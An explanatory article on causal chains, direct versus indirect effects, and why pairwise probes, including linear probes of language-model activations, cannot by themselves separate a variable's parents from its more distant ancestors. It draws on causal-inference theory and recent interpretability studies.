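# Telling direct from indirect dependencies in what a model has learned about a causal chain

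## Causal chains, direct effects and probes

Smoking damages the lungs, and damaged lungs leave people short of breath. If we assume that smoking causes breathlessness only through lung damage, the three variables form a causal chain, a series in which each variable acts on the next. A language model trained on enough medical text is likely to learn all three links: smoking to lung damage, lung damage to breathlessness, and smoking to breathlessness. A researcher who examines the model two variables at a time will find the link from smoking to breathlessness as readily as the others, but the result for that pair won't show that the link runs through lung damage.

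The problem is much older than language models. The geneticist Sewall Wright was drawing diagrams of causal chains in 1921. Statisticians, epidemiologists and philosophers have since developed a vocabulary for them, which neural network researchers have borrowed.

### Graphs, parents and interventions

A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Most of the theory assumes that the graph has no loops, so no variable affects itself, even indirectly. A variable is a parent of Y if it has an arrow into Y, and an ancestor of Y if a path of arrows leads from it to Y. If smoking causes lung damage, which in turn causes breathlessness, smoking is a parent of lung damage and an ancestor, but not a parent, of breathlessness. Lung damage is the intermediary, which much of the literature calls a mediator.

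A causal link is direct only relative to a chosen set of variables, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines it that way. If we add airway inflammation to a graph between smoking and lung damage, smoking is no longer a direct cause of lung damage, even though nothing about smoking has changed.

An intervention sets a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes without otherwise interfering with the system. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill. The knob controls the gas level, the gas level and the igniter together control the flame, and the flame controls how well the meat cooks. With the knob on high and the igniter pressed, the meat comes out well done. If somebody instead sets the flame to low by other means, such as kerosene and a match, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because an intervention affects other variables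 only if they are downstream. In the causal graph, intervening on a variable means erasing every arrow that points into it.

Interventions also give an exact test for an arrow. X is a parent of Y if changing X changes Y under at least one fixed setting of all the other variables. For example, the gas level makes no difference to the flame when the igniter is off, so an experimenter who tried only that setting would miss the arrow from gas to flame.

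### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of X on Y is the change in Y when X takes a new value and everything between them is free to respond. A randomised trial normally measures this. The direct effect is the part that remains when all the intermediaries in the chosen set stay fixed, and the indirect effect is the part that the intermediaries relay. Writing do(x) for an intervention that sets X to x, x* for a baseline value, z for a fixed value of the intermediary Z, and E for an average, the definitions of Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, come to this:

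- total effect: E[Y | do(x)] − E[Y | do(x*)]
- direct effect with Z fixed at z: E[Y | do(x), do(z)] − E[Y | do(x*), do(z)]

The indirect effect has no such simple formula. An experimenter can block the relayed path by fixing the intermediary, Z, but cannot block only the direct path by fixing any variable. Pearl therefore leaves X at its baseline and changes only Z, to the value it would have taken under the new X. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020), a later paper with the same title as Pearl's, describes the "natural" indirect effect as the change in Y that results from changing Z alone in this way. The natural direct effect is the change in Y when X changes and Z keeps the value it would have had at baseline.

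The direct effect of a cause can depend on whether the intermediary is fixed at a chosen value or left at its baseline value. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin stays at its untreated level, which is none, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin is fixed at a normal dose, the drug works, so the direct effect at that dose is not zero. Both results are correct answers to different questions, so anyone who reports a direct effect in a system where causes interact like this has to state the value at which the intermediary was held.

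The split can also be expressed as a proportion. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) asks what fraction of the effect of giving up smoking on heart attacks does not go through high blood pressure. James Robins and Sander Greenland formalised this question in 1992, defining direct and indirect effects that add up to the total effect.

The direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. In an example that Pearl takes from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, a contraceptive pill may raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it indirectly, because the pill prevents pregnancies and pregnancy promotes thrombosis. If the two effects happened to cancel, the total effect would be zero, and a trial that recorded only pill use and thrombosis would find no effect even though there is an arrow between them. So a small total effect doesn't rule out an arrow, and a large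 one can come entirely from indirect paths.

### A chain with numbers

The simplest chain for calculation is X1 → X2 → X3, where X1 can stand for smoking, X2 for lung damage and X3 for breathlessness. The variables are standardised, which means that each has mean 0 and variance 1. The equations are

X2 = 0.8 · X1 + U2

X3 = 0.5 · X2 + U3

where U2 and U3 are independent random disturbances that stand for everything else acting on X2 and X3. The coefficients are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic and have no medical meaning. X1 does not appear in the equation for X3, so there is no arrow from X1 to X3.

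Raising X1 by one unit raises X2 by 0.8 on average, which in turn raises X3 by half as much. The total effect of X1 on X3 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, all of it indirect.

The correlation between X1 and X3 is also 0.4. This follows from Wright's path-tracing rule, which Pearl (2013) sets out for standardised variables in *Linear Models*. Multiplying the coefficients along each open path between two variables and adding the products gives their correlation. A path is closed if two arrows meet head to head on it. The chain has one open path from X1 to X3, and its product is 0.4. The correlation equals the total effect here only because nothing outside the chain acts on both X1 and X3. A shared cause would open another path and add to the correlation without adding to the effect.

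| Pair | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect and correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| X2, X3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X1, X3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A look at X2 settles the matter. Among cases with the same value of X2, the slope of X3 on X1 is

(0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0 / 0.36 = 0.

Without X2, a direct arrow of strength 0.4 explains the figure of 0.4 as well as the chain does, and provably no score computed from that pair alone can distinguish the two. The aspirin difficulty doesn't arise in linear systems like this one, because the direct effect is a single coefficient whatever the value of the intermediary, and the indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

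### Pairwise probes

A pairwise probe is any procedure that takes two variables and returns a score for the link between them. The correlation of 0.4 is the simplest example. Researchers who study trained models use several others, and using most of them requires some idea of what can be measured inside a network.

A neural network turns its input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes on the way are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each token (a word or a piece of one) has a running vector of activations called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes how each layer adds to this vector twice. First, an attention block brings in information from other tokens and adds its output. Then a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately, adds its own. The vector at any depth is the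 token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers can therefore split the vector into contributions from individual components.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on frozen activations to predict some property. The term goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted one classifier to each layer of a network without affecting the network itself. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) applies the method to pairs of steps by concatenating the residual-stream vectors from two points in a model's work and training a logistic regression to predict whether the later step depends on the earlier one. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses a well-known weakness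 of such probes: success shows that the activations correlate with the property, but leaves open whether the model uses it.

Other scores need no extra classifier. The model computes attention weights, which set how much one token draws on another at a given point. Belinkov reviews work that uses these weights to identify grammatical links between words. Another score is sensitivity, which measures how much an output changes relative to a small change in one input. In a model that reproduced the numerical chain, X3 would have a sensitivity of 0.4 to X1 if X2 could change in response to X1. If the model took X2 as a separate input and the experimenter held it fixed, the sensitivity would be 0.

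An ablation disables a component, typically by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and records how the output changes. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) describe the general method, which is to run the model normally, run it again with the component forced to another value, and subtract one output from the other. They call the difference an indirect effect because the input influences the output through that component. The same difference is the component's own total effect, since every later part of the network can respond to the change. Having two names for one quantity often causes confusion, and an ablation score alone does not show whether the component acts on the output directly.

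The last kind of probe is a question in words. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) ask language models whether A directly causes B and require a yes or no and a confidence from 0 to 100. They ask this about each ordered pair of variables, so a chain of three takes six questions. The word "directly" limits the question to direct links, but the model's answer may not respect the distinction between direct and relayed links.

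Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC needs no cut-off between "link" and "no link", but it depends heavily on which false cases are in the test. If a probe always ranks direct links above unrelated pairs, but ranks them above relayed links only half the time, its score depends on the mix of false cases. When a tenth of them are relayed pairs and the rest are unrelated, its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which looks excellent even though the probe is useless for finding the chain.

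### Where the chain can lie

The variables in a chain may be events in the world that the model describes. Kumar and colleagues use the example of viral exposure, infection and a positive test. Exposure leads to a positive test only through infection, and researchers want to know whether the model has learned this. They can change the wording of a question but cannot intervene on the infection itself, so they have to compare the model's answers with an outside standard, usually a graph that experts have published.

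They may also be parts of the model's input. Sun and Kazakov study agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling external software. One call looks up a customer and returns an identification number. A second uses that number to fetch an order, and a third might use an item number from the order to arrange a return. The third call depends on the first through the second. One can largely establish the true links by checking in the log whether the output of one call appears in the arguments of another.

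The chain may also consist of the model's own components. Mueller and colleagues treat the network's entire computation as a causal graph whose variables are neurons or attention heads (the separate units inside an attention block). Unlike a doctor, an experimenter knows this graph's arrows exactly and can set any variable to any value. But the graph is huge and dense. Components add to a shared residual stream, so an early one can affect the output directly through the stream and indirectly through later components that read from it. Separating those routes takes special techniques such as path patching.

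Evidence about one of these chains is not necessarily evidence about another. For example, a model could correctly answer that smoking causes breathlessness by damaging the lungs, yet get from "smoker" to "breathless" when completing a sentence without any internal step that corresponds to lungs.

### Why the difference matters

Changing an indirect cause works only while the intermediary still passes on its effect. In the numerical chain, once something fixes X2, no change to X1 will move X3, and a person who took the 0.4 for a direct link could not explain why. Editing an early component to change a model's behaviour can fail in the same way when a later component carries the influence. Intermediaries also matter for explaining behaviour. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model refuses a request because it represents the request as toxic or because the text mentions a particular demographic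 group. The answer bears on how the model will treat the next request, and finding it requires knowing what lies between input and refusal. A list of everything that each component eventually affects would not provide this information. A chain of ten variables has nine arrows but 45 pairs in which one variable affects another, and an account that presents all 45 as equivalent obscures the nine direct links that show how the chain works.

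## Why one pair at a time cannot reveal the direct links

In the numerical chain, the correlation of 0.4 between smoking and breathlessness fitted a chain and a direct arrow equally well. Other pairwise probes are ambiguous in the same way because of three premises: the probe's score depends only on the two variables under test, a distant descendant depends statistically on its ancestor, and encoding that dependence helps a model predict well. When all three hold, a probe for smoking and breathlessness gives a positive result whether or not there is a direct arrow between them.

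The premise about descendants assumes causal faithfulness. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (2012) defines this as the assumption that the only independences among the variables are those the graph implies. The graph A → B → C implies that A and C are independent among cases with the same value of B, but not that they are independent overall. So under faithfulness, learning A should change the odds of C.

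The numerical chain shows why a model would encode this. With no information, the best guess of X3 has an average squared error of 1. Knowing X1 cuts the error to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Knowing X2 cuts it to 0.75, and adding X1 then does not reduce it further. So the link from smoking to breathlessness helps a language model only when a text leaves out the state of the lungs, as many texts about smokers do.

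### Different graphs, identical answers

The ambiguity would remain even if the model knew the whole causal graph. *Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical perfect expert who knows the entire true graph but answers questions about two variables at a time. The expert says that one variable causes another if an arrow, or any path of arrows, leads from the first to the second.

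Suppose the true graph is A → B → C. The expert says that A causes B, B causes C, and A causes C, and answers no to the three reverse questions. Now suppose the true graph also has an edge from A to C. All six answers stay the same, because A already counted as a cause of C. A procedure that works only from these answers receives the same input in both cases and must return the same graph, so it's wrong in at least one of them. Asking more questions of the same kind or processing the answers more cleverly won't help.

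Correct yes/no answers about pairs reveal which variables are ancestors of which others, but *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) notes that graphs with the same ancestral relations can still differ in their edges. In *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, Jahn and Janzing (2026) prove that, assuming faithfulness and no loops, a complete list of pairwise statements is consistent only if it includes an arrow from X to Y wherever there is a path from X to Y. Many people would describe the chain A → B → C by answering yes for A and B, yes for B and C, and no for A and C, but that list is inconsistent by this criterion.

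The number of graphs that fit the answers grows very quickly. Take n variables in a line, where the expert's answers show that each one affects all the later ones. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs. The n−1 pairs of neighbours must have arrows, because no other variable lies between them to relay the effect. Each of the remaining (n−1)(n−2)/2 pairs may or may not have a shortcut edge, and neither choice changes any answer. The number of compatible graphs is therefore

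2^((n−1)(n−2)/2)

which is 2 for three variables, 64 for five and about 69 billion for ten. The pure chain is the sparsest of these graphs.

A researcher who asks whether each variable causes each other one, and draws an arrow for every yes, gets the densest graph, with an arrow from each variable to all its descendants. Vashishtha and colleagues count one false arrow from a variable to every descendant that is not also its child. A chain of ten variables therefore gets 36 false arrows alongside the 9 true ones. In their example, pollution and smoking cause cancer, which causes breathlessness and a positive X-ray. The true graph has four arrows, and a perfect expert's answers add four false ones, from each of the two exposures to each of the two effects of cancer. The order of causes is still correct, so Vashishtha and colleagues recommend asking experts for an order and using other methods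 to remove the false arrows.

### Can a threshold remove the relayed links?

Most probes return a number rather than a yes or no, and an influence often fades as it passes along a chain. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses Michael Moore's argument that causation, as we ordinarily understand it, comes in degrees and can weaken along a chain, much as courts don't hold people responsible for sufficiently remote consequences of their actions. If indirect links always scored lower than direct ones, a researcher could discard the low scores.

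They don't. Two links of 0.9 relay an effect of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is far more than a direct link of 0.3. Both can occur in the same chain. In X1 → X2 → X3 → X4, with standardised variables and coefficients of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the correlations are:

| Pair | Link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | direct | 0.9 |
| X2, X3 | direct | 0.9 |
| X1, X3 | relayed | 0.81 |
| X3, X4 | direct | 0.3 |
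| X2, X4 | relayed | 0.27 |
| X1, X4 | relayed | 0.243 |

A cut-off of 0.28 keeps all three direct links but also the false one from X1 to X3. Any cut-off high enough to remove that false link also removes the true link from X3 to X4. A cut-off works only if the weakest direct link scores higher than the strongest indirect one, and you can't tell from the scores alone whether it does.

There is something to the intuition about fading, though, and the data processing inequality makes it exact. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if the two are independent. The inequality states that if W affects Z only through Y, then

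I(W; Z) ≤ I(Y; Z)

where I is the mutual information. In other words, passing a signal through an intermediary cannot add information about where it came from. In the table, X4 has a higher correlation with X3 than with X2, and a higher one with X2 than with X1. So anyone who knows the order of the variables, and knows that each has at most one parent, can find the chain by giving each variable the earlier variable with which it shares the most information.

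*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) shows that a model can learn this procedure through training, without anyone programming it. In the paper's task, the value of each token in a sequence depends on one earlier token, its parent. The pattern of parents is the same in every sequence, but the rule that turns a parent's value into probabilities for the dependent token's value changes between sequences. The paper proves that in a simplified two-layer transformer, the first attention layer learns to put almost all of each position's weight on its parent. Training pushes up the weight on each earlier position, but most strongly on the parent, because of the data processing inequality. Since the attention weights at a position must add up to 1, the total weight on the other positions shrinks as the parent's weight grows.

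This result is consistent with the argument about pairs because the attention weights here depend on far more than two variables. Each weight refers to two positions, but its value comes from comparing all the earlier positions. The parent is also always in the sequence, so the model gains nothing by attending to a more distant ancestor instead. When Nichani and colleagues gave tokens two or three parents, they found that a different attention head learned each parent, but they left the proof for that case to future work.

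With several parents, even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose G acts on three intermediaries with a coefficient of 0.8 each, each intermediary acts on C with a coefficient of 0.3, and there are no other arrows. By the path-tracing rule, the correlation between G and C is 3 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.72. The correlation between any one intermediary and C is 0.3 + 2 × (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.684, where the second term comes from the shared cause G. So G, which has no arrow into C, correlates more strongly with C than any of C's three parents does. Mutual information gives the same ranking if the variables are normally distributed. The inequality still holds, because it compares G with the three intermediaries taken together rather than with any one of them.

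Correlation can mislead even in a single chain, because it measures only linear dependence. Suppose A takes the values 2, 1, −2 and −1 equally often, and each link moves the value one step around the cycle 2 → 1 → −2 → −1 → 2. Then A and B have zero correlation, as do B and C. But two steps around the cycle reverse the sign of any value, so A and C have a correlation of −1. A threshold on the absolute correlation would therefore discard both direct links and keep the indirect one.

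Ordinary machines can behave similarly. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) describes systems in which variables with only an indirect connection have correlations above 0.95, while the correlations along each direct link are indistinguishable from zero. An ideal thermostat, an example usually credited to Milton Friedman, shows how this can happen. The weather affects a house's energy use through the indoor temperature, which the thermostat keeps constant. Energy use therefore follows the weather closely, while the indoor temperature correlates with neither. Unlike the chains above, this system has a feedback loop.

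### What an intervention on one variable adds

If a researcher sets A at random and C changes, the change cannot be due to a shared cause of A and C or to an effect of C on A, either of which could explain a correlation. But the experiment measures only the total effect of A on C. In the numerical chain, that effect is 0.4, the same as a direct arrow of strength 0.4 would give.

Intervening on one variable can show that it is an ancestor of another rather than merely associated with it, but cannot show whether the link is direct. In *Ancestral Causal Inference* (2016), for example, comparing data from interventions with ordinary observations yields ancestral relations. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) notes that intervening on any ancestor changes the effect as long as no other intervention takes place along the path. An experimenter can tell a relayed effect from a direct one by fixing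 something along the path, but that requires a third variable.

Methods that do separate parents from more distant ancestors all use other variables. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) starts from a graph of ancestral relations and tests whether each arrow is a real edge or stands for a longer path. Some combination of interventions and variables held constant will make Y independent of a more distant ancestor, but holding other variables constant never makes Y independent of a parent. *Proxy-Adjusted Causal Discovery from Targeted Interventions* (2026) first perturbs one variable and looks for a response elsewhere. The perturbation acts directly on that variable alone and can affect others only along paths of arrows, so a response establishes ancestry. The method then tests for a direct edge by conditioning on the other ancestors, which blocks the indirect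 paths. In linear models without loops, all the direct effects can also be calculated from a complete numerical table of total effects, but not from a single entry.

The order of events in time doesn't help either. One series of measurements Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. According to *Graph Topological Aspects of Granger Causal Network Learning* (2019), a positive result for two series on their own means either that the first is an ancestor of the second or that both receive information from a common source. Researchers still use pairwise tests in large systems because they are much easier to compute.

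### Chains that leave no trace

Besides giving too many positive results, pairwise tests can miss a real link. The simplest case is cancellation, as with the contraceptive pill and thrombosis. If X2 = 0.8 · X1 + U2, as before, but X3 = 0.5 · X2 − 0.4 · X1 + U3, then the effect of X1 on X3 through X2 (+0.4) cancels the direct effect (−0.4). Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, point out that with three variables, tests of independence cannot detect such a cancellation. The data fit equally well with a graph in which X1 and X3 are unrelated causes of X2.

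In a linear chain without shortcut edges this can't happen, because a product of non-zero coefficients is never zero. In a nonlinear chain it can happen even without a cancelling path. Suppose smoking raises lung damage from 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale, and breathlessness begins above 5. A chemical accident brings the damage to 9 in smokers and non-smokers alike. If accidents are equally common in both groups, smoking affects lung damage and lung damage affects breathlessness, but smokers are no more likely to be breathless than non-smokers. Marx and colleagues call this a failure of transitivity.

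Cryptographers produce such failures on purpose. Vilasini and Colbeck (2022), in *A general framework for cyclic and fine-tuned causal models*, describe a general who must send a one-bit message through two lieutenants, one of whom is a traitor. He gives each of them a random bit, making the two bits equal if the message is 0 and different if it is 1. If we treat the pair of bits as one variable, the message affects the pair, and the pair determines the first lieutenant's bit. But that bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the message, so neither observing the message nor changing it reveals a link between them. An ally who receives both bits recovers the message by combining them with XOR, which gives 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match.

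XOR can also hide direct links. If X and Z are independent fair coins and Y is their XOR with some random errors, then both coins are parents of Y, yet every pair of the three variables is independent. Only a test that uses all three variables together can detect the dependence.

Exact failures of faithfulness require finely balanced parameters. In linear systems with normally distributed noise, and in systems of discrete variables, they have probability zero if the parameters are chosen at random from a continuous range. But near-failures are common enough that, as Marx and colleagues note, violations appear surprisingly often in finite samples. A missing link between A and C is therefore some evidence that little of A's influence reaches C, but it does not refute the chain. The evidence for the chain is in the links from A to B and from B to C.

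Philosophers discuss the same cases when they debate whether causation is transitive. David Lewis held that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Christopher Hitchcock disagreed. According to *Graded Causation and Defaults*, even those who reject transitivity in general accept it for simple chains in which the final effect would not have happened without the first cause. The smoker whose lung damage stays below the threshold is not in such a chain, because his breathing would be the same if he had never smoked.

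### The list of variables decides what is direct

Pairwise questions are also a problem because a link is direct only relative to a chosen set of variables, and asking about one pair limits that set to two. In an example from Vashishtha and colleagues, an expert asked only about smoking and respiratory disease is right to draw a direct arrow, but should leave it out once the set includes lung damage. The mistake comes when a researcher copies the arrow from the two-variable answer into a graph with more variables.

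For linear models, the rule for dropping variables from a list is exact. Let Γ be the table of direct effects, Y the variables that stay and Z the ones that go. Jahn and Janzing give the direct effects among the remaining variables as

Γ_YY + Γ_YZ (I − Γ_ZZ)⁻¹ Γ_ZY

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Γ_YY holds the old direct effects among the variables that stay. The second term adds every route that leaves Y, passes through dropped variables and comes back: Γ_ZY covers the step out, the inverse adds up all the routes among the dropped variables, and Γ_YZ covers the step back.

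Dropping X2 from the numerical chain gives 0 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The two-variable model is then

X3 = 0.4 · X1 + U

where U = 0.5 · U2 + U3 absorbs the disturbance that used to enter at X2. This model gives the same predictions as the full chain for everything one can observe about X1 and X3, and for every intervention on either of them. The arrow of 0.4 is a genuine direct effect in the shorter list and a purely indirect one in the longer list, so no measurement on the pair could show that it is "really" one or the other.

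When a chain is nonlinear, data on its two ends can hint at a missing variable between them. *Causal Discovery with Cascade Nonlinear Additive Noise Models* (Cai, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which X2 is a steep S-shaped function of X1 plus noise, and X3 is a cubic function of X2 plus noise. At each link, the noise has a constant spread, whatever the value of the cause. When X2 is missing from the data, X3 varies more at some values of X1 than at others, which a single link with constant noise spread could not produce. A researcher who was sure that every direct link had constant noise spread could infer that something lay between X1 and X3. Without that assumption, a single direct link whose noise spread varied with X1 would explain the same data.

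## What probes of hidden states find along a chain

A linear probe trained on a model's hidden states (its activations) at only two points can still draw on more information than a correlation between two variables, which contains nothing about a third. The residual-stream vector at one token can hold information from any earlier token, so a vector recorded at the end of a chain may reflect the intermediary as well as the cause. The researcher can also label direct links as true and relayed links as false in the probe's training examples. The proof that pairs are ambiguous therefore doesn't rule out a successful probe of this kind, though its success depends on what the activations contain.

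### Tool calls that feed one another

Sun and Kazakov looked for this information in an agent, the language model Qwen3-32B, which they ran on 120 customer-service tasks in a simulated shop. They kept the 105 runs with at least two calls to the shop's software. Their graph has an arrow from one call to a later one if four or more consecutive characters of the first call's output reappear in the later call's arguments. The runs contain 1,129 pairs of an earlier and a later call, and 286 of these pairs have an arrow.

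For each call, they took the residual-stream vector just after it and averaged it over seven of the model's layers, so the logistic regression had 10,240 inputs for each pair. They trained the regression on all runs but one, tested it on the remaining run, and repeated this until every run had been the test run. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.869.

Because the labels depend on the rule about reused text, they miss some real dependencies, and some of the "direct" links may be redundant. If the agent counts the items in an order and passes on the total, the rule produces no arrow, because the total never appeared in the earlier output. If two earlier calls both return the same customer number, the rule produces an arrow from each, even if the agent needed only one.

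### What the controls rule out

A probe with 10,240 inputs and 286 true cases could easily succeed for uninteresting reasons. The runs are also similar, because the agent typically finds the customer, fetches an order, and changes or cancels it. Sun and Kazakov therefore compared the probe with several others.

| What the probe receives | AUROC for direct links |
|---|---|
| Residual-stream vectors | 0.869 |
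| The same vectors, with shuffled labels | 0.491 on average, 0.565 at most |
| Position of the calls in the run | 0.792 |
| Position and names of the tools | 0.823 |
| Position, names of the tools and overlapping text | 0.830 |
| Position and vectors from a network with random weights | 0.738 |

Shuffling the labels destroys any real relation between activations and arrows. If a probe trained on shuffled labels still did well on the runs left out, the test itself would be at fault. In 500 shuffles, no probe scored near 0.869.

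The position control is much harder to beat. It reaches 0.792 using only five numbers, such as how far apart the two calls are and how many calls the run contains. The activations add 0.077, so most of the probe's advantage over guessing can be obtained without looking inside the model.

Even an untrained transformer mixes information about tokens and their positions, which a probe can sometimes exploit, so a network with random weights serves as a control. Vectors from this untrained network made the position-based predictions worse, while vectors from the trained one improved them, so the extra information comes from something the model learned. That information goes beyond which tools tend to be used together, because the probe scored 0.774 among pairs that involved the same two tools.

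Stricter labels widened the gap between the probe and position alone. When Sun and Kazakov counted an arrow only if a whole identification number passed from one call to the next, the probe's score rose to 0.947 and the score for position alone fell to 0.658.

### Ancestors score higher than parents

A second probe, for relayed links, had an AUROC of 0.986 on 103 such links, well above the 0.823 that position gave. The pattern held when Sun and Kazakov repeated the experiment with other random seeds and with another model, Llama-3.3-70B. Scores rose with the number of steps between the calls, from 0.869 for one step to 0.974 for two and 0.995 for three or more.

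Sun and Kazakov warn against concluding that the model represents distant ancestors more clearly than parents, because the two tasks have different false cases and those in the ancestor task are easier to reject. The 843 false cases in the direct task include the 103 relayed pairs, which are probably the hardest to reject because the later call does depend on the earlier one, but indirectly.

Only 103 of the 843 pairs without a direct link are relayed, so the probe's AUROC of 0.869 for direct links doesn't establish whether it separates direct links from relayed ones, which is the distinction that matters for recovering a chain. A probe that ranked every direct link above every unrelated pair but below every relayed pair would get that distinction wrong every time, yet its AUROC would be slightly higher, at 740/843 = 0.878.

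What the ancestor score of 0.986 shows depends on whether the false cases include direct links. The paper's definition of the label implies that they do. If so, a probe that couldn't distinguish relayed links from direct ones would reach at most 0.86, and 0.986 would be strong evidence that the activations differ between the two. But Sun and Kazakov call the false cases "structurally easier", which fits better with a test that leaves direct links out. In that case, the score measures only how well the probe separates relayed pairs from unrelated ones.

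The rise with distance may be partly due to where the calls sit in a run. Calls three steps apart tend to be at opposite ends, such as looking up a customer and cancelling an order, and a probe can recognise a beginning and an end without representing the steps between them. The ancestor probe's advantage over the direct probe disappeared on TaskBench, a test in which the model writes its whole plan at once and the order of the calls nearly determines the graph. There the ancestor probe scored 0.888, the direct probe 0.894, and position alone 0.891.

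Better evidence comes from how often the direct probe adds a third arrow to a chain. Sun and Kazakov turned the probe's scores into yes/no predictions and picked out the cases in which it predicted arrows from i to j and from j to k. It also predicted an arrow from i to k in 30.7% of these cases, compared with the 42.9% expected if its predictions were independent. In a pure chain, a perfect direct-link probe would predict that arrow 0% of the time, and a probe that marked every ancestor would predict it 100% of the time. A rate below 42.9% suggests that the predictions lean towards direct links, which is how Sun and Kazakov explain the lack of transitive coherence. It is unclear how many of the i-to-k arrows are mistakes, because real shortcut edges can occur too, such as when several later calls use the same customer number.

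### Counting the steps

The correct answer to a yes/no probe for dependence is the same for A–B, B–C and A–C. A probe for distance should predict 1 for A–B and B–C, and 2 for A–C. If its predictions are accurate, a researcher can recover the chain by keeping only the pairs at distance 1.

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, trained such probes on reasoning problems (a DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph of arrows without loops). Their main test was ProofWriter, a collection of logic puzzles with known proofs. Each statement in a proof is a variable, and arrows run from premises to the conclusion they support. The model read a puzzle's facts and rules followed by a single statement, without any worked solution, and the researchers averaged its activations over the words of that statement. From these averages, three simple linear probes predicted:

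- depth, which is how far along the proof a statement lies, with the final answer deepest
- distance, which is the number of arrows on the longest path between two statements
- adjacency, which is whether an arrow joins the two statements directly.

Because distance is measured along the longest path, a distance of 1 between two statements means that an arrow joins them and no other path exists. But two statements joined by an arrow can also be more than 1 apart. In one puzzle, Fiona is green, green people are young, green and young people are smart, smart people are red, and people who are both green and red are nice. "Fiona is green" directly supports "Fiona is nice", but the longest path runs through young, smart and red, so the distance is 4 and would still be 4 if we deleted the direct arrow.

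The same is true of any shortcut edge, a direct arrow between two variables that a longer path also joins. Adding or removing one never changes the longest path, so even a perfect distance probe returns the same values for A → B → C with and without an arrow from A to C, just as the perfect expert did when answering questions about pairs. The distance probe can recover the chain, but only the adjacency probe can find the shortcuts.

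The adjacency probe doesn't make the others unnecessary, because it can score well without detecting the arrows themselves. In the test puzzles, 90% of pairs one level apart in depth have an arrow between them, against 8% to 11% of pairs two to five levels apart. Using depth alone to draw an arrow between every pair one level apart would find 82% of the true arrows, and 90% of the arrows drawn would be correct. To get around this, Zhong and colleagues grouped pairs by their difference in depth, so that depth couldn't help within a group. They found that arrows spanning more levels became easier to detect in later layers. This suggests that the activations contain some information about shortcuts, but the comparison rescales each group's scores to run from 0 to 1, so it shows where detection peaks and not how good it is.

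To rebuild a graph, Zhong and colleagues combined the three probes:

1. Take the statement with the greatest predicted depth as the final answer.
2. Point every possible arrow from the shallower statement to the deeper one, which rules out loops.
3. Give each statement except the final answer its most probable outgoing arrow.
4. Add any other arrow whose adjacency score is high enough and whose predicted distance is short enough.

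They tuned both cut-offs on separate puzzles. In Qwen3-14B, all three probes were most accurate around layer 25 of 40, and the best rebuilt graphs came from a fairly generous distance limit, since a strict one would remove the shortcuts. The rebuilt graphs tended to have too many arrows. In a worked example, the graph rebuilt from layer 22 had five of the six true arrows and few false ones. By layer 28, the longest true arrow had disappeared and several false ones had returned.

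The probes did much worse when the model saw a statement without the puzzle's facts and rules, and little better than guessing when the labels were shuffled. So the information comes from how the model processes the statement in context, not just from its wording.

### Direction without directness

A probe can work equally well on direct and indirect links because it detects something they share. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained a probe to tell questions that put a cause and its effect in the right order from questions that reverse them. They used 160 questions about everyday subjects for training, then tested the probe, without retraining, on questions about made-up words. Half of the new questions concerned adjacent variables, and half concerned variables joined through an intermediary.

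At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe was right on 84.4% of the adjacent questions and 91.3% of the transitive ones. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that they chose this layer after seeing the results. At layer 16, which they used in other experiments, the figures were 50.6% and 60.6%, so the probe did no better than guessing on the adjacent questions.

An indirect cause still comes before its effect, so there was no reason to expect the probe to treat direct and indirect pairs differently. Its success on both shows that one linear readout of direction can cover parents and more distant ancestors. If a researcher drew an arrow for every pair the probe ordered correctly, a chain would gain the same extra arrows, from indirect causes to their effects, as it would from a perfect expert's answers.

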